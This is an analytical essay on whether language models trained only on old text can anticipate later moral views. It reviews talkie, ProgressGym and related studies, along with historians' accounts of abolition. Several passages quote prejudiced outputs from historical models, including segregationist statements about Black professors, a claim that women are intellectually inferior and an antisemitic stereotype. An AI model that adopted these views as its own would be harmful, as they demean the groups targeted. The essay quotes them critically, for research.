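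Anderson thinks private reasoning played a fairly small part in the history of abolition. In the podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Examining Ethics, 2018), she discusses Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who recognized that slavery violated people's rights. Yet because he feared for the economy and the owners' fortunes, he proposed a transition so slow that most people then being born into slavery would have stayed enslaved for decades. He wanted equal rights for women immediately, and Anderson thinks only bias explains the difference.

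Public debate did not settle the matter either. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes Protestants who attacked slavery ever more forcefully while other Protestants defended it in ever more idealistic terms. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that the people they enslaved were better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson answers that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Enslaved people also broke tools, left plantations without a pass and published accounts of their lives, while abolitionists organized petitions and boycotted sugar. Anderson holds that sound moral principles are ones everybody could accept, so refusal on this scale was direct evidence against slavery.

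The experiments continued after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried different systems of free labour. Freed people disputed the terms and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them by reasoning from principle alone.

This is a problem for any test of a model that only reads and reasons. A model with a 1780 cutoff might conclude that slavery was wrong but should end over several decades. It would score very poorly against present opinion, even though Condorcet reached the same conclusion. The model might have failed for lack of experience rather than judgment, since nobody had yet seen how slave societies would work after emancipation.

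The experience a society does have can also mislead it. Buchanan and Powell point out that if a society allows women only a rudimentary education and menial work, they get few chances to show what they can do, and daily life seems to confirm that they are incapable. A model trained on that society's books could reason carefully from what it had read and still reach a false conclusion.

The problem is less serious for women's suffrage in 1913 than for an arrangement that nobody had tried, such as same-sex marriage for a model with a 2000 cutoff. By 1913 women had voted in New Zealand for twenty years and in Wyoming for more than forty, so people had written about how it worked.

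Anderson's account is open to several objections. Enslaved people resisted long before the eighteenth century. According to 80,000 Hours, they attacked slavery periodically in many civilizations and no enduring campaign followed, so resistance cannot be the whole explanation. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with *Asterisk*, the historian Brown traces the British campaign of the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, as the New York Review of Books describes his account, instead credits a sudden change in what people considered honourable, and he explains the end of duelling in Britain and of footbinding in China the same way. If either account is right, then by Anderson's own standard abolition looks less like learning, although a movement that began by luck could still have taught people something.

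Getting from the escapes to the conclusion also requires a moral principle. The escapes show that enslaved people hated slavery, but an owner who thought their wishes unimportant could admit this and continue to hold slaves. The principle needed is that rules must be acceptable to everyone who lives under them, and Anderson defends it with philosophical argument. So reasoning seems to contribute more to the conclusion than the history alone suggests.

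Some victims, such as animals and infants, also cannot organize, yet many countries have laws against cruelty to both. Other people must have taken up their cause out of sympathy or because of an argument. This is encouraging for the test because it suggests that thinking about someone else's situation is sometimes enough to reach the right view. Anderson could reply that the campaigners still had to disrupt business as usual before anything changed. That may be true of getting a law passed, but a model only has to reach the right view.

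### Wrongs that nobody sees yet

Present opinion could also be badly wrong even if it is better than past opinion. Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) gives two arguments that our society is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. The first is an induction from history. Nearly every past society did so, often while feeling proud of its morals. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. Hundreds of generations have believed their values were right, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours were the first to be correct.

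The second argument is about the number of ways to go wrong. Evan Williams mentions, among others, the hundred million pigs slaughtered each year in the United States, its very high rate of imprisonment and its neglect of the world's poorest people. Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that our practice is not catastrophically wrong. The probability that we are right about all 15 is

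0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so it is more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe. The figure depends on the issues being independent. If one mistaken principle lay behind many of them, the chance of having made no mistake would be higher, but a mistake would do more damage.

Errors in the answer key matter less when comparing models' average scores than when a good model disagrees with the key on a single question. If each of 15 verdicts in the key had a 95% chance of being right, the key would contain 0.75 errors on average, which would rarely change which of two models did better. But suppose a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the key's. The model would be right and the key wrong in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of cases, and the model wrong and the key right in 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. So when the two disagreed, the model would be right about 17% of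 the time. A 1913 model would lose marks for condemning the way we now raise pigs, even though the test is meant to find moral insights that we lack.

Evan Williams writes for fellow moral realists, and the induction does need an assumption like realism. If values changed at random, later generations would still judge every earlier one guilty, but their judgments would not be evidence of whether it had done wrong.

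### Standards that need no answer key

Because the later verdict is open to these doubts, standards of success that don't depend on it would help. One is whether a model's answers are consistent with principles expressed in its other answers. Condorcet pressed urgently for women's rights but was patient about ending slavery, and we can see that these positions fit badly together without knowing how history turned out. A researcher could ask a 1913 model whether people should have to wait for their rights because granting them would cost others money, and then ask the same about married women and about colonial subjects. If 85% of its answers about people in general were against the delay, but only 40% of those about colonial subjects were (invented figures), the 45-point gap would need explaining.

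Such a gap shows that the model should either change one of its answers or name a relevant difference between the cases, but it doesn't show which answer to change. A defender of slavery could become consistent, and so pass the test, by giving up the idea that people are equal. The researcher should also ask for the model's reasons, because some apparent inconsistencies depend on factual beliefs. Locke's exception for atheists, for example, rested partly on a belief that people can check, about whether atheists keep their promises.

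Another standard is how the model responds to good arguments and new facts. Suppose a 1913 model's answers oppose women's suffrage on the ground that most women don't want the vote. A researcher could show it an invented report from a country where nine in ten women turned out at the first election open to them. As a control, the researcher would show it an equally long report about that country's railways. If support for suffrage rose from 40% to 65% after the first report and from 40% to 50% after the second, the relevant fact would account for about 15 points of the increase.

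This is the best available check on Anderson's worry. A model that changes its stance after reading a report of the experience it lacked probably had some judgment but lacked information, while one that ignores the report has failed to respond to a reason that it had itself given. The check is limited because the model only reads about an experiment and doesn't live through it. Anderson also thinks that powerful people usually change only when others make it hard for them to go on as before. A model might be easier to persuade because it has no wealth to lose, but it learned some of its arguments from people who owned plantations.

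Someone must also decide which facts and arguments should change the model's judgments. This takes some moral judgment, though less than declaring one side right. The direction of the change isn't enough to decide this, because one argument can support different conclusions. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* describes writers who argued that slavery damages the minds of the enslaved. They were answering the racist claim that Black people were inferior by nature, but some people used the same argument to oppose immediate abolition. The argument might therefore make a model's answers more critical of slavery but less supportive of ending it quickly.

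Scoring a model on how accurately it predicts opinion requires the fewest moral assumptions. The researcher asks the 1913 model what share of Americans will favour votes for women in 2025 and compares its answer with the survey figure of 95%. If it predicts 70%, it is wrong by 25 points. Even a sceptic about moral progress can accept this measure, because it doesn't depend on whether the 95% are right.

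But a model can forecast well just by extending a trend. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern* (Leach et al., 2023), for example, traced a growing moral concern in language for people, animals and the environment. A bad forecast doesn't necessarily show poor moral judgment, either. If the timing of British abolitionism depended on the American Revolution, even a wise reader in 1760 would have had little chance of predicting it.

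Forecasts are more useful alongside the model's own stance. If a 1913 model predicts that women will win the vote and its answers also support women's suffrage, that support may just reflect the forecast. If its answers support suffrage even though it predicts that women will never win the vote, then it isn't following the trend it predicts, although it might be imitating the writing of a pessimistic suffragist.

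## What have these models said when asked moral questions?

No published study appears to have scored an era-restricted model on moral questions that people settled after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues describe tests of talkie on historical events and computer programs, and Luo and colleagues tested how well several models predict and recall events. *ProgressGym* deals with moral change directly, but its models did not learn from old text alone. The available evidence consists of one careful study that asked talkie moral questions for a different purpose, and individual answers that users and critics have published.

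In a careful study, Yakura and colleagues asked people to guess talkie's moral verdicts. They needed questions on which talkie would take a side and give a reason, and they describe in detail how they got them. Much of their procedure would be useful in a test of moral judgment, but some of its problems would carry over.

### Cutting 420 survey questions to twelve

The researchers began with about 420 questions from opinion surveys. Some came from a collection psychologists had assembled to study beliefs about moral decline, but most of those ask whether some behaviour has become more common, which talkie has no basis for answering. The usable ones were mostly Gallup questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. The researchers added 44 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions start in 1972.

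They then kept only questions that asked for a moral judgment, made sense to readers in both 1930 and the present, and did not depend on anything that happened after the cutoff. In 1954, for example, Gallup asked whether people approved of that year's Supreme Court decision on school segregation. Talkie's training data predates the decision, but a researcher can ask it about teaching children of different races in the same schools. The drawback is that Talkie and the poll respondents then answer slightly different questions.

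The wording also had to let the model supply the moral term. In 1969, for example, Gallup asked people whether premarital sex is wrong. The version for talkie named only the act and stopped at the word "is".

The researchers chose twelve of the 41 questions that passed this screening, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. These questions concern married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying a gun, and employing an openly homosexual teacher.

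Yakura and colleagues say that they picked twelve contested positions and that these are not a neutral sample of moral topics. Eight of the questions concern sexuality, reproduction, marriage or women's roles, so a single traditional outlook on family life could decide most of the answers. None of the twelve concerns colonial rule, war, poverty or the treatment of animals.

### Drawing out a verdict and a reason

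The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence and tried two to five versions on talkie at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Small differences in wording mattered a good deal. Talkie completed "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it meant giving birth, so the final version says "deliberately end a pregnancy". When a sentence about public relief opened with the amount the government spends, talkie completed it with an adjective of size, such as "large", instead of a moral verdict.

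At first the researchers had talkie complete each sentence with a verdict, followed by "because" and a reason. It tended to repeat the verdict as the reason. When they told it to avoid circular reasoning, words from the instruction turned up in the answers and the reasoning stayed circular. So they split the task into two calls. In the first, they asked for a one-word judgment. In the second, they gave talkie the sentence with that judgment filled in and asked it to continue from "The reason is that" in at most twelve words.

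They drew 25 answers to each question at temperature 1, which samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, plus one at temperature 0 for reference. Almost no reason appeared twice, so only the verdicts could be counted. For the guessing game, they chose one coherent, non-circular answer per question, preferring answers on the side talkie took most often. They did not edit any of the text.

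This procedure suits a guessing game better than a study of moral reasoning. Because talkie gave its verdict first and then had to justify it, the reason it gave may have played no part in producing the verdict. The selected answers also show talkie at its most coherent, so a researcher would need the rejected answers as well to measure how often it can give a sensible reason.

It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the answers. One appendix describes the model as having no instruction tuning, while another refers to the instruction-tuned system used in the experiment. The difference matters because Claude models helped train the instruction-tuned version, which could have picked up modern attitudes from them.

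### Talkie's verdicts

In one of the selected answers, Talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable because "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely ...". In another, it called spanking a misbehaving child justifiable because "it prevents him from doing worse". In a third, it called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

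The answer on interracial marriage, "unsuccessful", is a prediction about how such marriages turn out and not quite a moral verdict. The researchers had excluded survey questions that ask for predictions. Someone could expect these marriages to be unhappy in a hostile society and still think it wrong to forbid them. One participant guessed that talkie's answer would cite a "tainted bloodline", a different objection that could not be answered by pointing to happy couples.

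The model's sampled answers on spanking and euthanasia came out on both sides, so the answer the researchers selected represents only part of what the model produced.

Yakura and colleagues put the same twelve sentences to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, which took the opposite side from Talkie on ten of them. This is good evidence that training on old text gives a model different moral opinions from those of a present-day chatbot, at least on topics where one would expect a difference. But in 94 of 300 early samples (31%), GPT-5.5 judged the question itself instead of taking a position on it. The researchers then restricted GPT-5.5's first answer to two options but did not restrict Talkie's, so the procedure differed between the two models.

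A disagreement with GPT-5.5 also doesn't show that talkie was wrong, or that it failed to anticipate later opinion. GPT-5.5's answers reflect how OpenAI trained it, and people still disagree about several of the twelve topics, including abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty. The paper doesn't identify the two questions on which the models agreed. If most people in 1930 took the other side on those questions, talkie's answers would be much more interesting than if the consensus has hardly changed.

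### What the old polls can show

After choosing the questions and answers, the researchers compared talkie's majority verdicts with the oldest poll available on each topic. Talkie's verdict was on the same side as the poll for five of the eight Gallup questions. The researchers suggest excluding abortion, because the 1962 poll asked about particular cases and talkie was asked about abortion in general. Without that question, the verdicts match on five of seven.

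Neither result is far from chance. A model that chose sides by tossing a coin would match at least five of eight polls about 36% of the time, and at least five of seven about 23% of the time. (This treats the questions as independent, which they probably are not.)

The polls are also a poor guide to opinion in 1930. The earliest date from 1936, and the question about sex before marriage dates from 1969, almost four decades after talkie's cutoff. By then the people answering had lived through the Depression, a world war and the arrival of the contraceptive pill. An answer from talkie that disagrees with such a poll may still match the opinion of 1930, because the public may have changed its mind since. Agreement shows only that the model and the poll had the same majority answer. Suppose 90% of people disapproved of something in 1930 and 60% still did in 1969 (invented figures). A model that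 gave disapproving answers 55% of the time would count as agreeing with the poll but be far from the opinion of 1930. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence about the model's "voice" and not as a test against the opinion of its own era.

Talkie's answers about the date give another reason to doubt that its moral verdicts reflect 1930. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes asking 100 separate instances of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. The article suggests that the base model knows the 1920s well, but that post-training on etiquette manuals, some from as early as 1859, made the conversational version more Victorian. Talkie may still express opinions from the 1920s while naming the wrong decade. But if its answer about a married woman taking a job comes from an etiquette book of the 1850s, the 1936 poll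 is some eighty years too late to check it against.

The paper does not identify the three Gallup mismatches either, though they would be the most useful part of the comparison for studying moral generalization. If talkie's answers to those questions were more permissive than those of people polled years later, that would be a first hint that a model can move beyond the moral views of its era. The age of its training text alone could explain stricter answers.

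Publishing how the 25 draws split on each question would also help. On married women's paid work, where the poll is closest to the cutoff, 18% of Americans approved. If, hypothetically, 10 of talkie's 25 answers had approved, its support would be 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 59%. The majority verdict would match the poll, but the model would be more favourable to working wives than the public was. The researchers must have the real count in their records, and anyone could reproduce the exercise with 300 draws from a public model.

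### The effect on people

The study's main result is about its participants. Many people believe that morality has declined, although surveys repeated over the decades suggest that it has stayed fairly stable. Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking with an era-restricted model would weaken this belief. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its answers to four of the twelve questions. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, and people a hundred years ago, valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

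Among participants who talked with talkie, the average rating of people a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, and the belief in decline disappeared. Among those who talked with GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The perceived decline shrank more in the talkie group by 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The study measured this within minutes of the conversation, so the effect may not last.

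The choice of questions probably contributed to this. Someone who has just asked talkie about interracial marriage will think worse of the past than someone who has asked it about charity or keeping promises. Yakura and colleagues raise a related possibility. In free conversation, participants asked talkie mostly about women, race, homosexuality and immigration, topics on which past views differ most visibly from present ones.

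The study's most suggestive observation about moral generalization comes from those conversations. Participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but then made judgments about particular groups that contradicted it. One would expect this from a model that had learned a principle and failed to extend it. However, one author read and grouped the conversations without a formal coding scheme, and the paper gives no count of how often the contradiction occurred. Participants were also challenging the model during the conversations, and a small model may contradict itself under questioning on any subject. To learn more, a researcher would have to ask talkie about equality in general and about each group in separate conversations, then ask its modern twin the same questions.

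### Four requirements for a valid conclusion

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for studies of how people react to a model, and each applies to a moral test with little change.

| Requirement | What researchers need to establish | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Which texts shape the model's picture of the period, and where they came from | Readers take the output for what people believed, when it extends a partial written record |
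| Temporal integrity | That the cutoff holds in the whole system people use, as well as in the base model | Later information enters through prompts, search tools, safety filters or other parts |
| Interaction specification | What people encountered, and how much of it the researchers fixed beforehand | Choices of prompt, question and answer create the contrast that the study then reports |
| Comparative attribution | What the comparison model has in common with the historical one, and what it does not | The cutoff gets the credit for an effect of style, length, ability or refusals |

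The count of ten disagreements out of twelve depends heavily on which questions the researchers kept, so it doesn't by itself measure how far apart 1930 and the present are. A list that included robbing the blind or betraying a friend would have produced many more agreements. The researchers reduced this problem by fixing the answers before the experiment and recording which prompts they had tried. They also say they did not use the results of the old polls to select questions or answers. But they had shortlisted the General Social Survey questions by how far opinion had moved over the years, which probably made disagreements more likely.

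The study is weakest at explaining what causes the differences between talkie and GPT-5.5, as its authors acknowledge. GPT-5.5 is more capable, writes in another style and declines to take sides more often, and participants knew that they were talking to a historical model. The authors recommend using talkie's modern twin in a follow-up. The twin would be even more useful in a moral test, since it could show how many of the ten disagreements come from the age of the text and how many from OpenAI's post-training. A base model trained on ordinary web pages may well be less progressive than GPT-5.5.

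### Answers from users and critics

The other published answers are anecdotes. In most cases nobody reports how often the model gave the same answer or how it answered a slightly different question.

The starkest examples come from *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026), a critical essay by three doctoral students, two of them historians. When asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child, talkie answered that it would not, that "Black and white should be kept separate", and that black professors should teach only black pupils. The essay also quotes talkie describing a woman as "inferior to a man intellectually".

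The answer about the professor is consistent with talkie's answer on interracial marriage in the guessing game, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But the question addresses talkie as a parent, which encourages it to play a character, and many of the characters in its training text were segregationists. Talkie might draw on different sources and answer differently if asked whether a university may refuse to hire a man because of his colour, which is also closer to a question about justice.

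Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using talkie to talking with an educated gentleman of the high imperial era, fascinating and well read but "full of bad ideas". It gives no examples of those ideas. Such reports probably exaggerate how uniform the model's opinions are, because people are more likely to share an offensive answer than a bland or decent one.

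Talkie's makers expected answers like these. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, they acknowledge that it can reproduce racist or discriminatory attitudes common in its period, and they chose not to sanitize it. Polay and colleagues criticize that choice, arguing that the makers had already skewed the model by training on the print that was easiest to obtain, and that a casual user could mistake the view of a white elite for what everyone in 1930 thought. The only safeguard Polay and colleagues found was a separate model, added after the release, that hides flagged messages behind a warning with a button to show them.

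For a moral test, the makers were right not to train talkie to avoid offensive answers, since that training would have been another way for modern norms to enter the model. The added filter does less harm because it hides text without rewriting it, but anyone collecting answers through the public website should record the hidden ones too. The critics' suggestion of a better warning, explaining that an answer gives at best a narrow view of the past, would not hinder researchers.

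Prejudiced text from a base model is even harder to interpret. Kocur gave two of the small Polish models the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a standard heading of the period, and both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic study, with made-up statistics that contradicted each other. One line gave 700,000 foreign Jews, and another, three lines away, gave 82,000 Jews in the whole province. The larger model continued a neutral opening about news from Warsaw with a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.

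As Kocur notes, the phrase names the topic, so these samples show only that the models can produce such writing when prompted for it. In newspapers of the time, a column under that heading was likely to be hostile, and a base model is trained to predict likely text. The same model might complete a sermon on loving one's neighbour just as fluently. To estimate its stance, a researcher would have to compare its completions of many openings that do not already favour one side.

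Göttlich and colleagues claim that Ranke-4B reproduces the moral judgments of its periods, but they print no answers to support this. If full documentation confirms the claim, the result would suit historians, who want the 1913 version to answer as people did in 1913. In a test of moral generalization, however, a model that always did so would score no better than its era.

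## Can the direction of moral change be learned from a series of past centuries?

Talkie and TypewriterLM each represent a single moment. A model with a 1913 cutoff may show which moral views fit the text of its time, but not which way those views were moving. With models of several periods, researchers could look for a direction of change and ask where it leads from the present.

*ProgressGym*, from 2024, is the most developed attempt to learn the direction of moral change from past centuries. It warns of value lock-in, in which AI systems trained on present opinion keep repeating it to their users until society stops correcting its moral mistakes. The project's leader, Tianyi Qiu, warned of a "societal echo chamber filled with like-minded AI systems" in an unsuccessful funding request, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*. As a remedy, the project proposes progress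 alignment, which means training AI systems to learn from dated text how moral views have improved and to carry on improving in the same way.

### A model for each century

The project's text runs from 1221 to 2022 and totals 38 gigabytes, nearly all in English. About two-thirds comes from a collection of legal documents, and the rest from the Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg and a library of early English books. The researchers first removed garbled passages and notes using fixed rules, which cut about 15% of the characters. They then had Mistral-7B, a small modern model, clean up what was left, telling it, among other things, to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English.

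Eighteen models stand in for the people of the 13th to 21st centuries, two for each century. Both are copies of Meta's Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, trained further on text from that century.

To train the models to answer questions, the researchers used GPT-4 to select about 3,000 examples from existing instruction data, keeping only exchanges that someone with any belief system could have had at any time in the past thousand years. Using the same value-neutral set for every century was a good idea because it means that differences between the models' answers can't come from differences in post-training.

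The researchers then turned each model's values into numbers. They started with 1,868 questions, including moral dilemmas and items from psychological questionnaires, and expanded the set to 5,104, partly with AI-written scenarios. In one of the original questions, a student who has missed a graded assignment can accept the situation or invent a family tragedy. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to choose each answer, averaged over several wordings, and combined the results into 19 scores, including scores for honesty, group loyalty and views about the nature of the world.

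Each model thus becomes a list of 19 numbers. To compare two lists *a* and *b*, the researchers used cosine similarity,

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions. High values are easy to get when all the numbers are positive. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on honesty and 0.4 on loyalty, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. They rank the two values in opposite orders, yet their similarity is 0.88.

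### Human values as a hidden state

*ProgressGym* treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe acting without direct access to the true state of affairs. A doctor treating an infection is in this position, since the doctor can't see the infection but can order tests and watch the symptoms. In this case the hidden state is what people value, and the process has six parts:

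- *S* is the set of possible states of human values. The state in each century is the set of internal numbers of that century's model.
- *A* is the set of questions and requests that the AI system can put to that model.
- Ω is the set of answers it might get back.
- *O* gives the probability of each answer, depending on the question and the hidden values.
- *T* describes how values change from one century to the next, possibly under the AI system's influence.
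- *U* is the score for the whole run.

The AI system has access only to the answers and must work out the values behind them. A single answer is weak evidence, because the same model might answer differently next time. Each step lasts a century, so a run has at most nine steps.

### Following, predicting and co-evolving

In the following task, the AI system receives each century's preferences between pairs of answers and adjusts to them. Its score is the sum of its similarity to each century's model over the run, with a maximum of 8.

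The prediction task supplies the same information but gives more credit for resembling later centuries. For each century, the score adds the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one. With three centuries and similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, in date order, the total is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.3. If the 0.9 came last instead, it would count three times, for a total of 2.7. The maximum score over the whole run is 45. The scoring therefore treats later values as progress, which is open to dispute.

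In the co-evolution task, the AI system can also change the people. The researchers fine-tune the stand-in for humanity on the next century's answers, which represent the course of history, and then on the AI system's answers, which represent its influence. They score the stand-in as in the prediction task, out of 45. An AI system that only reinforced current opinion should slow the stand-in's progress.

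The researchers compared lifelong methods, which retrain the AI system on each century's preferences as they arrive, with extrapolative methods, which forecast future preferences and train the system on those. One extrapolative method scores a preference for answer A as −1 and a preference for answer B as +1. If the 17th-century model prefers A and the 18th-century model prefers B, a straight line through the two scores gives 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3 for the 19th century. The method treats this as a strong preference for B and includes the pair of answers three times in the training data. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead.

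Every method had two variants, one that built on the previous century's system and one that started afresh each time. The researchers also tried two training techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preferences between answers to train a separate scoring model, then trains the AI system to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the AI system directly on the preferences, without a scoring model.

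| Method | Following, out of 8 (RLHF / DPO) | Predicting, out of 45 (RLHF / DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, building on the last system | 3.58 / 7.03 | 23.25 / 31.68 |
| Lifelong, starting afresh | 4.28 / 6.91 | 16.84 / 31.34 |
| Straight line, building on the last system | 0.58 / 6.95 | 5.09 / 31.33 |
| Straight line, starting afresh | 6.24 / 6.78 | 27.16 / 31.00 |
| Curve, building on the last system | 2.55 / 6.68 | 18.07 / 30.07 |
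| Curve, starting afresh | 6.75 / 6.62 | 29.49 / 29.81 |

With DPO, forecasting didn't help. The system that adopted each century's values was also the closest to later values, though the differences are small. With RLHF, the curve-based system did best at predicting, but it also did best at following, where forecasting should not help. It probably led because it was more stable. Repeated training sometimes destroyed a system's ability to follow instructions, and a round that produced no usable answers scored zero.

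The runs that finished had co-evolution scores between 36.5 and 39.0. The curve method with DPO scored highest, narrowly ahead of the lifelong method with RLHF, and both extrapolative methods failed with RLHF. The researchers tested only the 8-billion-parameter models and call the results exploratory. Even without that caveat, the scores give little sign that any method had learned a direction.

### Prediction or memory?

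A high score would also have been hard to interpret. Llama 3 had already learned about the abolition of slavery, votes for women and much else from modern text before it was trained on text from the 13th century. Fine-tuning a modern model on old text adds to this knowledge without removing it. If a system trained on the answers of the 16th-, 17th- and 18th-century models came close to matching the 19th-century model, it might have found a trend, or it might have recovered modern values that were in all of those models from the start.

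The text isn't purely historical either, since Mistral-7B rewrote some of it in modern English. One published sample, dated 1269, begins with a modern transcriber's note and continues in English too modern for the 13th century. When asked about God and the King, the 70-billion-parameter model for the 13th century answered, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which reads more like a modern encyclopedia entry than something a medieval subject would say.

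The researchers' checks suggest that the old text changed the models only a little. On worldview questions, models of distant centuries generally differed from each other more than models of neighbouring centuries did. On questions about moral foundations such as harm and fairness, all nine models were very similar. The researchers explain this similarity by proposing that some basic morality has been fairly stable throughout history, but the same pattern would appear if every model had kept most of Llama 3's values. They acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends, and they later trained a second set of models to try to improve this.

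Recent work on modern models gives some idea of what a series based on memory would look like. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pair showing how one country answered the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Six models estimated the percentage of people choosing each answer in each year. Where opinion had clearly shifted, a model's estimates for the two years were both closer to the real result from just one of those years in 80% to 87% of pairs. Each estimate was closer to the result from its own year in only 9% to 15%. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion moved markedly between 1999 and 2022, but a later model from the Llama 3 family gave nearly the same estimate for both years.

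The models tended to get the direction of large shifts right but to understate their size. Daryani and colleagues likewise found that no model they tested captured the full change, and that the models exaggerated movement in countries that had changed little. Naming a year in a prompt is different from training on a century of text, so the comparison is loose. Still, these results suggest that a series built on a modern model could be smoother than real history, and so easier to predict.

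### What a series trained from scratch would need

Training each model only on text from its own period or earlier would fix this, but there isn't enough text to do so for all nine centuries. At about four characters per token, 38 gigabytes is roughly 10 billion tokens, or about 1 billion per century if spread evenly. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 1 billion tokens is enough for a model of about 50 million parameters, the size of the smallest Polish model described earlier. Medieval English would supply far less than the average. A realistic series would start around 1800 and use steps of ten or twenty years, which would also give more points for estimating a trend.

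The mix of documents should stay the same in every period. *ProgressGym* warns that its sources change over time, so what looks like a change in values could be a shift from religious books to court opinions. Researchers would also have to keep the texts' original wording and write the moral questions in terms that readers in every period would understand. They should compare the probabilities that models give to fixed answers instead of relying on conversation. In *Chronologic*'s tests, models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the likelihood of answers, but couldn't compete with commercial models when writing freely.

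Counting only each model's most common answer would miss many shifts in opinion. In Bangladesh, the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs where opinion had shifted.

Researchers would then need to choose their forecasting method using the earlier periods and test it on later ones not used in that choice. The test should include reforms that people later abandoned, such as Prohibition, because extending the trend from the decades before 1920 in a straight line would wrongly predict even more support in the 1930s. Repeating the exercise in several languages would also help, because English print records only one course of history, and a method that works on it may depend on accidents of that history.

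No published study appears to have repeated *ProgressGym*'s tasks with models trained from scratch, though some of what this requires now exists. Ranke-4B would provide a short series if its builders released it. The more recent TiMaGPT series consists, according to Kocur, of small models trained on news and old versions of Wikipedia pages. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes larger models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on web pages from 2013 to 2025 in date order. Their makers also filtered the instruction data for references to events after each cutoff, though this wouldn't remove later attitudes. They built the series for economic research and didn't test its moral judgments. Yakura and colleagues asked moral questions of one model from 1930 and one from the present, which is too few to show whether a change was steady.

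Work on lock-in has continued without historical text. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a record *M* of its user's values *V* and updates it at a rate λ, while its influence pulls the user back towards the record with strength α:

new *M* = (1 − λ)*M* + λ*V*

change in *V* due to the assistant = α(*M* − *V*)

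Suppose a user's position on a question has just moved from 0 to 1, while the record is still at 0. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2 (invented values), the record moves up to 0.1 and the assistant pulls the user back to 0.8. Tomašev and colleagues found that strong, unchanging alignment can stop people from adapting when conditions change, and that more adaptive assistants reduce the problem. But their simulation assumes that there is a best set of values at each moment and that it drifts at random, so it can show how lock-in might happen but not which way values ought to move.

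Even a perfect series would leave one difficulty that *ProgressGym* calls foundational. Extrapolation can strengthen or weaken preferences that people already have, but much moral progress seems to come from new concepts. A trend fitted to answers to a fixed questionnaire cannot produce a new question. *ProgressGym* suggests that AI systems that reason about moral philosophy might fill this gap. A test on a single era-restricted model is meant to measure something closer to that ability than to extrapolation.

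### Measuring moral change in the text itself

Another way to find a direction of moral change is to measure the moral associations of words in dated text, without using conversational models. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. It uses a separate set of embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999, based on Google's collection of scanned books. It then takes morally positive and negative words from a dictionary and averages the embeddings of each group to find its centre.

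A word's moral polarity then depends on which centre it is closer to. If its distance is *d*₊ from the positive centre and *d*₋ from the negative one,

probability positive = e^(−*d*₊) / (e^(−*d*₊) + e^(−*d*₋)).

Distances of 1.0 and 1.2 give a probability of 0.55. When Xie and colleagues held back dictionary words one at a time, the method classified 89% of them correctly, averaged over the decades.

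Some of the results look right. "Slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moved towards vice, with a drop around the time of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved the other way. But "cheerfulness" and "candour" were among the ten nouns that moved most sharply towards the negative side, which is hard to believe as moral history. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers to check this list against. They could compare the method with a 2013 survey on only eight topics, and the correlation with how acceptable people found those topics was 0.48.

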